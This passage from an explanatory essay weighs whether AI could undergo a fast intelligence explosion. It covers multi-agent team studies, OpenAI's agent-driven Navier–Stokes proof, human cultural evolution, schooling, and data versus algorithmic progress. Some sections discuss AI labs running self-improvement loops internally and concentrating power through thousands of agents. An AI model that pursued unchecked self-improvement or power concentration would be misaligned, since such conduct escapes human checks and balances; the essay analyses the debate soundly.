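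The changes are relative. In financial analysis, for example, the average score rose from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a team with a coordinator. One agent could look up regulatory filings while others checked different sources. In Minecraft planning, each short step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

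Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a mathematical reason to expect such losses. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent has in front of it, and *M* the messages that members of a team pass to each other. If the team derives every message from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising can lose information about the answer but can't add any. An ideal single agent could also write the same messages for itself and reach the same answer, so it can never do worse than the team.

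Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens (the pieces of words that language models read and write). The single agent came first or statistically tied for first at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. They point out that real models use long or cluttered text badly, so a team that breaks it up can sometimes do better. The proof also assumes that nobody on the team learns anything beyond *C*. An agent that runs its own experiment or talks to a customer brings in new information, so the inequality does not apply to a society whose members learn different things.

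Many teams of agents do badly because they are poorly designed. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems that design such teams automatically. The teams mostly did worse than a single model that answered five times and took a majority vote, even though some cost ten times as much. The systems also assigned many redundant roles. On a set of financial puzzles, a team designed by human experts did much better than the automatically designed ones.

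Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, found even larger losses in customer service. Across about 7,950 simulated conversations, teams scored on average 28 percentage points lower than single agents. Without a token limit, teams at best matched single agents, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. However, a human company organised like these teams would probably struggle too. The agent that planned the work never saw the descriptions of the tools the other agent was using, and about three quarters of its instructions to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written.

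It is also unclear whether teams become less useful as models improve. Kim, Gu and colleagues found that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. They offer this as a rule of thumb, and the statistical effect behind it doesn't hold under a stricter test. Jwalapuram and colleagues found large gains from teams only on very hard mathematics, and only with the two strongest models they used, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

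More recent models also gain from teamwork on tasks where a single agent already scores well above the 45% mark. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compared one agent with four working in parallel. The score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on command-line tasks, from 90.4% to 92.2% on web research, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a test of finding security flaws. The four agents finished sooner but used more tokens, so these results don't contradict the studies with equal token budgets. A company with spare chips may care more about speed than about saving tokens.

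### Ten thousand agents in one laboratory

In September 2026, OpenAI used a far larger team, of about 10,000 agents, to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down, because a smooth force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started. They sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens.

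If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, each worked on its own and sent a message about every twenty minutes. A single agent writing at the same speed would have needed about a century to produce as much text. In Patel's podcast episode *Noam Brown* (2026), Brown, who works on teams of agents at OpenAI, says that teams are less efficient than a single agent because no member has all the context. But teams avoid a wait of years. Brown adds that there isn't yet good science on teams of this size. OpenAI hasn't reported whether 1,000 agents would also have found the proof.

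The agents had links to human society. They could read a stored copy of the internet, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes them as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Staff told some groups to look for a proof that the equations always behave well and others to look for a case where they break down. After about 100 agents solved a related problem in about 50 hours, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. Staff also used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

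OpenAI began the project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour was about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had actually solved a related problem. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but Scientific American reports that the final proof followed a similar method. Outsiders therefore supplied the mathematics the agents built on and a hint about where to look. But the search for the proof took place inside one company and lasted less than four days.

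### Can a laboratory contain the society?

A defender of the narrow view can accept most of what Evans and colleagues say about organisation and still expect a software explosion. Human institutions take years to build, and nobody can rerun one with different rules to see what changes. A laboratory could give the same problem to hundreds of differently organised teams of AI agents, score their results within days and keep the best arrangement. AI systems could then improve their own organisation the way they improve their code, and this would speed up the self-improvement loop inside the laboratory.

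AI teams also have advantages that human teams lack. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that agents can read each other's code and experiment logs, and presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Companies have good reason to develop these advantages. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicts that teams will be used more as tasks get longer.

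Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, nevertheless thinks that coordination could limit an explosion. The usual models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same factor however many there already are. Trammell argues that only a limited number can work usefully at once, partly because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. The useful research effort is therefore the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current methods of coordination can absorb.

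Suppose a company increases its AI workforce from one million to one billion. If, as Davidson and Houlden estimate, each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by about 23%, progress would be eight times as fast. If the company could use only ten million of these researchers productively, progress would be twice as fast.

The outcome depends on how quickly coordination improves. If it keeps pace with the research workforce, an explosion goes ahead as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens, but more slowly. If it improves more slowly than both, automation may raise the rate of growth without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Nobody knows which is most likely, since researchers have barely studied the question.

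Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. This similarity between copies is the best reason to think a laboratory would still need people and rival AI systems outside it. But that need may be temporary, as Trammell expects developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

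If a laboratory can contain the society it needs, the policy advice from Evans and colleagues becomes less convincing. They warn that fear of a single runaway mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist". Yet 10,000 agents owned by one company can concentrate power much as a single mind could. The checks and balances that Evans and colleagues recommend require institutions with different owners and aims, and a company wouldn't create those just by running more copies of its model.

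Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools delay that point. Researchers could test whether the agents also need a wider society by comparing closed groups of copies with groups that have the same compute but can also consult human experts, read new publications and work with other companies' models. On the narrow view, the closed groups would keep up, at least in AI research. If they fell further and further behind, or stalled until someone outside gave them a new idea, that would be strong evidence for the social view.

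## What human evolution and schooling show about culture and brains

Humans are the only species whose abilities are known to have taken off. Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about six million years ago. Humans have since built nuclear power stations and landed on the Moon, while chimpanzees still crack nuts with stones. Both sides of the dispute about an intelligence explosion appeal to this gap. People who hold the narrow view take it as proof that a modest change to a mind can bring an enormous gain in power. People who hold the cultural form of the broad view, such as Hanson and Chollet, think most of the gain came from accumulated knowledge, which a better mind doesn't supply by itself.

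### Two explanations of the same gap

Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Yudkowsky thinks size explains little of the difference between the two species, because an organ can grow quickly when natural selection favours it. If a scaled-up ape brain had been enough, our ancestors would probably have become human much sooner. He attributes most of the difference to better algorithms, meaning better ways for the brain to process information.

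Yudkowsky also takes the growth of the human brain as evidence against the idea that each step up in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, since a fourfold increase was enough to get from ape to human. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking were worth little, he argues, a mutation that let the brain do the same work on slightly less energy would lead selection to favour a smaller brain. But brains kept growing as their algorithms improved, so the improvements must have made additional brain tissue more valuable.

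In a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's main point was that human brains can do much more than they evolved to do. They evolved for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people, but they can also handle the physics, chemistry and metallurgy behind a nuclear power station, which no ancestor had needed. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argues that some small changes to a mind must open up many fields at once, and that AI developers might find one. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our mental machinery and less than 10% of our impact on the world.

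In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich explains the gap through a feedback loop between culture and genes. On his account, a person without inherited know-how is not much more capable than an ape. Once our ancestors had cooking, hunting techniques and special tools to learn, the better learners left more children. Brains grew, people became better at learning from each other, and more know-how built up for the next generation. Most species never enter this loop, because a big brain's drawbacks outweigh its benefits until there is a lot to learn, and know-how doesn't build up until brains are big. Henrich suggests that living on the ground got our ancestors past this obstacle. It freed their hands, let them find tools that others had left behind, and forced them into larger groups for protection against predators. He admits that this part is speculative.

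The timing of human progress supports the cultural explanation. Vinding points out that the leap in science and technology happened between early humans and us, not between chimpanzees and early humans. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and for all but about the last 12,000 years, people with brains much like ours had no farms, metal or writing. Whatever set their brains apart from those of other apes wasn't enough to produce civilisation without a long accumulation of knowledge.

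Yudkowsky accepts that the later part of the rise needed no new brain, but he focuses on the fact that human brains could absorb the knowledge at all. In his 2013 paper he imagines transferring skills directly between chimpanzees so that they could accumulate what they learned. He thinks they would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

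*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) reports the most direct attempt to separate the two explanations. The experiment tested the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that people are born with special skills for learning from others and that most of their other advantages develop from these. The rival hypothesis is that larger brains make people better at everything, including memory, reasoning and planning.

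If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, toddlers should outdo apes on every kind of task. If the cultural hypothesis is right, children at some age before reading and school should be ahead only in social skills. Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The tests took each child or ape three to five hours.

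| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Tracking hidden rewards in space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Judging quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Understanding causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communicating | 72% | 57% | 55% |
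| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The result looks like what the cultural hypothesis predicts. Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and by far the largest difference between them was in learning from a demonstration.

However, the children and chimpanzees tied on causal reasoning only because of one task, which each participant tried once. They had to use a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, and 74% of the chimpanzees succeeded but only 23% of the children. On the other three causal tasks, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward, the children averaged about 80% and the chimpanzees 63%. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may therefore be broader than social learning. It could be a general ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

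The chimpanzees were also ten years old on average. Children later surpass chimpanzees in every area, but this experiment can't show why, because older children have had both more exposure to culture and more time for their brains to mature.

Later results raise doubts about how well the tests measure intelligence. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, which to the researchers' surprise did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. Apes may be no cleverer than monkeys or ravens, or the tests may fail to detect the differences. If the tests do fail in this way, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees doesn't prove that their general intelligence is equal. The huge gap between them in copying is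 much harder to attribute to flaws in the tests.

Culture may also produce better individual minds. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans with Bornean ones, which are less sociable in the wild. All the animals lived in zoos under similar conditions, and the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. One explanation is that when animals have more chances to learn from each other, selection favours good learners, who also do better alone. This fits Henrich's loop, and it means that brains can matter even if the cultural account is right.

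### How groups keep and improve what they know

Chimpanzees invent things. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes an experiment with 16 ways of getting a reward. In an hour, chimpanzees on their own discovered an average of 1.5 of them, and groups discovered more than six, which isn't surprising because a group has more animals trying. The result suggests that a shortage of inventions isn't what holds chimpanzees back. But they rarely build on existing inventions.

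A group has to keep a skill before it can build on it. If each learner copies the skill correctly with probability *p*, a chain of learners lasts 1/(1 − *p*) steps on average. That is ten steps at 90%, twenty at 95% and a hundred at 99%. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo uses the jump from 90% to 95% to suggest why culture might suddenly become useful once a species copies well enough. A commenter replied that some skills, such as catching a fish, are much easier to copy than others, such as building a house. The number of skills a species can keep might then rise gradually, even if the species becomes able to keep each one quite suddenly.

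Henrich proposed in 2004 that the size of a group matters too. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better through luck or experiment, and a larger population produces more of these lucky copies. The average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *N* is the number of learners, α is how far the most common copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill grows only if *N* is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). For an easy skill with α five times as large as β, 84 people are enough. With α nine times as large, it takes about 4,550.

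Henrich applied this to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people later stopped making bone tools and catching fish, and when Europeans arrived, their toolkit was much simpler than those on the mainland. Henrich argued that a few thousand isolated people were too few to maintain the harder skills. Vaesen (2016) counters that models like Henrich's work only under implausible conditions and that their predictions conflict with the archaeological record. People may also drop a tool because they have found a better use for their time.

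Comparisons between other societies haven't settled the matter. Researchers found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, on ten Pacific islands and in two samples of 40 and 45 food-producing societies. They found no such link among 34 hunter-gatherer societies, the kind Tasmania had.

Laboratory experiments have also produced conflicting results. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes one led by the evolutionary biologist Maxime Derex, in which 366 male students worked in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each watched a video about making an arrowhead or a fishing net, then drew his own version in a computer game that scored how much food it would catch. They did this 15 times and saw their teammates' designs and scores after every round. Most started with something worse than the example in the video. By the end, the groups of 8 and 16 had matched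 or beaten it, with little difference between them. Henrich, who wasn't involved, said that "it's better to be social than smart."

But Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that the larger groups had done worse. Since the two analyses reached opposite conclusions, the experiment is weak evidence about how humans became powerful.

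A second experiment, by Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues, varied the number of teachers. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, newcomers in some chains could learn from only one person in the previous generation, while in others they could learn from five. Participants with five teachers made markedly more progress on the tasks, which included tying complex knots. But when Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) had people build paper planes, the smaller populations improved most (*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*).

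The pattern of contact between people may matter more than their number. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, combined people and simple learning programs in a computer-based task. Groups made more complex objects than anyone could alone in the same time, and they did best when they were large but only partly connected. If everyone sees everything, a group can presumably settle on one approach too early.

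Derex and Boyd also found that individual reasoning played an important part in producing innovations. Reasoning isn't always necessary, though. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* cites experiments in which people improved a technology just by copying whatever had succeeded, without anyone understanding why it worked. So a culture can accumulate useful knowledge without brilliant members, but Derex and Boyd's result suggests that better thinkers would produce more innovations for it to accumulate.

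### What schooling adds

Schooling lets researchers study how culture affects people living today. In 2018, the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. People who stay in school longer may have been more able to begin with, so Ritchie and Tucker-Drob used only studies that had some way of accounting for this.

| How the studies separated schooling from prior ability | Gain from one more year of school |
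| --- | --- |
| They took earlier test scores into account | 1.2 IQ points |
| They compared people before and after a change in the law on schooling | 2.1 points |
| They compared children born just before and just after a cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 points |

The average score on these tests is 100, and about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A gain of a few points per year of school is therefore substantial, although it isn't clear that the gains keep adding up over many years.

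IQ scores have also risen from one generation to the next. Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek (2015) pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 points per decade since 1909. Human genes can't have changed enough in that time to explain the rise. The gains were larger in solving unfamiliar problems than in acquired knowledge, so people weren't just learning more facts. But schooling can't explain the whole gain, because nutrition and health improved over the same period.

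Both findings fit Chollet's point that surroundings limit what a mind can do. They probably understate culture's effect, because intelligence tests leave out most of what schools teach. Learning calculus, for example, may not raise a student's score.

Even so, no amount of schooling would teach a chimpanzee calculus. The brain limits what an individual can learn, and culture determines how much of that they do learn. Because all the pupils are human, studies of schooling measure only the effect of culture, and can't show what a better-designed mind would learn from the same lessons.

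### A billion learning steps in each generation

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope offers a different explanation of why human abilities grew so suddenly. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden gain in ability across many fields, which some researchers expect in AI because it happened in humans.

Animals improve in two ways. Individuals learn during their lives, and natural selection slowly changes the genes of the species. In most species, nearly everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, so lasting progress depends on the genes. Human culture lets people pass on some of what they learned. Pope estimates how much difference this makes:

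1. Suppose a brain adjusts itself twice a second, which Pope considers a conservative figure.
2. A generation of 20 years contains about 630 million seconds, so one brain makes over 1.2 billion adjustments.
3. In the same 20 years, natural selection takes one step.
4. If only one part in 10,000 of what a person learns enters the culture, that is still worth more than 100,000 adjustments.

Culture therefore moves roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

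The inputs are rough guesses, and the third step treats a generation of selection as worth only one adjustment in one brain. Selection might be worth far more, because it acts on a whole population and many genes at once. But even if it were worth a thousand adjustments, culture would still be over a hundred times as fast. A rough calculation is therefore enough to explain why human abilities took off once knowledge began to accumulate.

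On this account, individual brains had been capable learners all along, but almost everything they learned had been lost. No small change suddenly made them far better. Pope expects no similar jump in AI capabilities, because developers don't discard learning on that scale. To imitate evolution, a company would have to train a huge number of models for a billion steps each, delete them all, make one small change to the design and start again. Companies instead put most of their compute into one large training run and keep the result.

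Companies do usually train each new leading model from scratch, which seems to throw away what the previous one learned. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times as much compute as the last. If every model takes ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used about 11% as much as the new one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). If each takes three times as much, the figure is 50%. Even perfect reuse of that work would fall far short of a 100,000-fold speed-up.

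A trained AI agent that spends days on a problem can learn a lot about it, but much of this is lost when the task ends unless somebody saves it. This loss is closer to the human situation before writing than anything in Pope's comparison. However, agents can leave notes, and developers can train later models on successful attempts. Better ways of keeping these lessons could improve AI significantly, but companies are already getting some of that benefit.

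Pope still thinks a fast take-off could happen in either of two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, so that progress speeds up sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. This loop is central to the narrow view. Or AI systems could seek out new training data for themselves. To improve at bioengineering, for example, an AI might gather and analyse biological data in a very fast cycle.

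He expects both routes to be less abrupt than the human take-off, and the gains to be less general. He thinks people became good at so many things because science kept giving them more to learn from, and that an AI would also need data from each new field. He doubts that AI systems could get far by refining existing data without new experiments. If he is right, even a fast take-off could produce the unevenly capable AI that Reed expects.

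A reader objected that humans seem to have had at least two take-offs. Pope's account may explain the first, when people began to accumulate culture, but abilities jumped again much later, once enough people lived together. If human intelligence produced this second jump, the cause might be something about intelligence in general, and AI could go through a similar jump.

### What natural selection favoured

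Christiano has another reason to expect AI to develop more steadily than humans did. In a passage that Ngo quotes, he argues that natural selection favoured chimpanzees that survived and had offspring, not those that advanced science, technology or culture. An individual gains little by passing on knowledge, even if the group would eventually benefit enormously. So there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at culture, but selection didn't favour them. When the selection pressures changed, human abilities rose quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so they should find such improvements as they go along.

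The history of training data somewhat supports this argument. Our ancestors had little culture to learn from, so they developed few cultural skills, and without those skills they built up little culture. Language models have had the internet to learn from since the beginning, so there was no long period in which they could have used human knowledge but had no access to it.

Ngo finds Christiano's argument plausible but not convincing, because chimpanzees might lack culture for other reasons. He gives 45% to Christiano's explanation, that selection didn't directly favour cultural skills, 40% to the possibility that these skills are of little use to an animal without other human-like abilities, and 15% to the possibility that they are too complex for such an animal to acquire. He calls these estimates very rough. The last two explanations would leave room for sudden progress in AI, because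 an important skill might become useful, or possible to learn, only when a system has the other skills it depends on.

AI developers can overlook good ideas too. Ngo recalls that the field largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. If researchers overlook a good idea while compute keeps growing, it may bring a much bigger jump when they try it. Developers also can't always train for what they want. They may train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, which would make them more like natural selection than Christiano suggests.

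In the comments on Ngo's post, Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, defends Christiano with an analogy to a physics student who takes up abstract algebra late and learns it very quickly. The student's algebra skills seem to leap suddenly, but the student had been learning physics steadily and hadn't been trying to learn algebra. Shah argues that human culture likewise looks sudden because evolution had been selecting for something else. He says that to make AI comparable, Ngo would have to show that developers aren't selecting for intelligence.

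Shah's reply is persuasive about AI companies as a whole, which clearly do select for intelligence, but it doesn't rule out Ngo's case of an idea that everyone overlooks. Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that Christiano had shown only that AI might develop differently from humans, and then assumed that it would develop smoothly. The human example shows that a small change can bring very broad gains, and such a change remains possible in AI even if developers are looking for it. But we can't tell from one species how common such changes are.

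### Whether it could happen again

The cultural account seems to limit what better AI could achieve. If most of the human advantage came from starting to accumulate knowledge, an AI can't gain the same advantage by starting again. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky considers the objection that going from sharing nothing to sharing 1% of what each person learns might multiply a civilisation's achievements more than going from 1% to 99%.

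He answers that the invention of printing doesn't fit this view. People had been sharing knowledge through speech and writing for thousands of years, yet the gains that followed printing seem larger than those from either. He also doubts that such a young species has already crossed every important threshold, since humans still can't copy skills from one brain to another or redesign their own brains. But he admits that the historical growth record can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

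Printing is a fair counterexample, although growing populations and better institutions also contributed to the gains. It suggests that a society that already accumulates knowledge can still benefit a great deal from accumulating it more effectively. In the model of copying chains, a skill that each learner copies correctly 95% of the time lasts twenty steps, while one stored in a file can last indefinitely. However, perfect copying only prevents losses and doesn't create new knowledge.

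The most important reply to the cultural argument is that better minds could help culture grow. A culture's growth depends on how much its members discover and how much of that they keep. For most of recorded history, people mainly improved how much they kept, through writing, printing and schools. If reasoning contributes to innovation, as Derex and Boyd found, a society of better thinkers should accumulate knowledge faster. An AI company could work on both discovering and keeping knowledge at once. In Henrich's own account, better brains and richer culture each made the other more valuable over a long period, but this process was limited by how fast genes changed.

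So people can agree about human evolution and still disagree about AI. Someone who accepts Henrich's account might expect a fast take-off, because an AI isn't limited by the size of a birth canal or a lifetime of a few decades, and may not need a large population to make up for such limits. Yudkowsky's account is compatible with a slow take-off if AI developers have already found the small changes that bring broad gains. The chimpanzee comparison is weak evidence for either speed and is more informative about breadth of ability. Early humans presumably had brains capable of learning calculus, but they went without it for hundreds of thousands of years because nobody had worked it out.

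## Where AI systems get their knowledge and whether they can make more

Language models learn calculus from textbooks, lecture notes and forum posts that people had written before companies started training the models. A training program cuts this text into tokens and gives the model the beginning of a passage. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue a text on almost any subject. It predicts the next line of a physics solution better if its parameters capture some physics, so it learns knowledge along with grammar.

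Models need far more text than people do. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while leading models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions, roughly 50,000 to a million times as much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training sets grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year, and the web is growing much more slowly. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that trillion-token collections already cover most of the web that automated programs can reach.

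The narrow view requires that a laboratory can keep improving AI alone. It can if the human knowledge that AI has already absorbed is enough. If AI still needs new knowledge, its progress depends on people who keep producing it, unless AI systems can do so themselves.

### Models as cultural technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large model is a way of using information that other people have accumulated, much like writing, print or a library. (One co-author, James Evans, later made the case for the social view.) They think it is a mistake to treat models as intelligent agents. They also compare models with markets. A price sums up what millions of buyers and sellers know but leaves out nearly all the detail, and a model does something similar with text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter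 is indirectly using the writing of thousands of earlier job applicants and the judgments of workers whom AI companies pay to rate answers.

On this account, more data and computing power won't make a model able to innovate. Culture needs inventors as well as imitators. People can act on a changing world, notice that they were wrong and change their minds, and Farrell and colleagues thought in 2025 that AI was very far from doing this. They expected models to be least accurate about whatever is rare in the training text or entirely new. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 follow-up, *AI as Social Technology*, attributes this to training for good average performance, which sacrifices accuracy in rare situations to gain accuracy in common ones.

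It is hard to dispute that models got their knowledge from human text, but they can do more than summarize it. In 2026, AI systems solved many mathematical problems that no human had solved. The warning about new situations still matters for an intelligence explosion, because an AI that leads a field of research will mostly be dealing with things nobody has written about.

### How much progress has come from data

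Measurements of software progress usually count better algorithms and better data together. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, claims in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that better data may explain most of the measured gains.

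Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, tested this in a study published in September 2026, which Patel discusses in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative pair: a public recipe for building and training a model, and a public collection of text. The recipes ran from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, drew on the whole web and used a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

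Patel and Han then trained small models on combinations of old and new recipes and text, such as the 2019 recipe with the 2025 text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, and calculated how much less compute the newer version needed to match the older one's score. With the largest training budget, 10^19 operations, the newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

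These figures are less precise than they look. If the two gains multiplied, the 2025 recipe and text together would be 44 times as efficient as the 2019 pair. But when measured together, they improved by 57% a year, which would make them only about 15 times as efficient after six years. Yet Patel and Han found little sign that a new recipe worked only with new text, since the sum of separate effects for recipe and text explained 88% of the variation in scores.

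The small scale of the experiment matters more. The largest budget was a billionth of the 10^28 operations that Davidson and Houlden suppose for the first fully automated AI researcher. A small model can't store much, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can learn from mediocre pages too. Strict filtering may harm a large model, because it leaves so little text that the model has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in recipes are also meant to keep enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure.

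*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests how much a small experiment can miss. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, known innovations accounted for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the rest seems to come from changes that help more as compute grows, especially the switch to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. Patel and Han's ratio might therefore shrink or even reverse at the scale of a leading model.

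The choice of tests also affected the result. The Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions, patents and computer code, did much worse than OpenWebText, although it was newer and larger. Patel and Han suggest that knowledge of law or medicine didn't help on their tests, which were in ordinary English. Tests of such knowledge could rank the collections differently.

People who hold the broad view can take the result as support. If data explains most of the progress, then AI has been advancing on what people wrote, and algorithms have mattered less than the word "algorithmic" suggests. Patel had earlier drawn a similar conclusion from the fact that freely available models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can collect a leading model's answers and train on them, but it can't copy the training tricks that way. (Researchers who change jobs can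 take the tricks with them, though, so the short lag is weak evidence.)

Patel now thinks the result supports the narrow view. The text improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic data, which didn't require expertise in law or biology. They could train small models on different selections of text and keep whichever selection worked best. Automated researchers could presumably do the same much faster.

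Patel's reading fits the study better, because most of these collections are selections from the same archive of web pages. The twelvefold gain came from using existing knowledge better and didn't require people to supply anything new. But selecting from the same pages can't keep producing gains forever. The study also left out methods that add knowledge, such as paying experts or training on checkable tasks, so it can't show whether AI will need a flow of new knowledge later.

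### Text written by AI

A company that runs short of human text can have a model write more, but this fails badly in its simplest form, where each model writes all the training text for the next. A fact that appears once in a million sentences has about a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of a million, and then no later model can learn it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also lists errors that arise because a network can't represent the true pattern exactly, or because training doesn't find the best version of the network. These errors and the sampling losses build up, usually within a few generations if the models don't get enough fresh human data. This resembles the way a chain of learners loses a skill when somebody copies it wrongly. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought the problem,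 known as model collapse, to wide attention.

Companies avoid this by keeping the original text and adding synthetic text to it. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models on different mixtures for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. When there was a large amount of training text, models trained on one third rephrased web pages and two thirds ordinary ones reached the same prediction accuracy five to ten times as fast as models trained only on ordinary pages. Training only on rephrased pages gave no such speedup, and models trained only on textbooks that a model had written from keywords did notably worse than those trained on ordinary web text.

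Niklaus and colleagues compared ways of rewriting web pages. The best collection of ordinary text they tried led to an average score of 13.77. In their main experiments, half the text was ordinary, and when the other half was pages rewritten as mathematics problems, the score rose to 15.31. Rewriting pages as tables, lists of questions and answers, or tutorials also helped. The table gives the scores for rewriting models of different sizes.

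| Size of the model that learned from the text | Rewritten by a model with 270 million parameters | Rewritten by one with 1 billion | Rewritten by one with 27 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 million parameters | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 |

A model with 27 billion parameters contains far more knowledge than one with a billion, yet the pages it rewrote were no more useful. Kang and colleagues likewise found little benefit from using models with more than about eight billion parameters for rewriting. This suggests that rephrasing helps by presenting what is already on the page in a form that is easier to learn from. It makes better use of existing human knowledge but adds little to it.

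To get something new, a laboratory needs a way to tell good output from bad. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on images it generated. The images degenerated without checking, but when an outside checker removed bad ones, after 40 rounds they looked about as good as those of a model trained on 60,000 real images.

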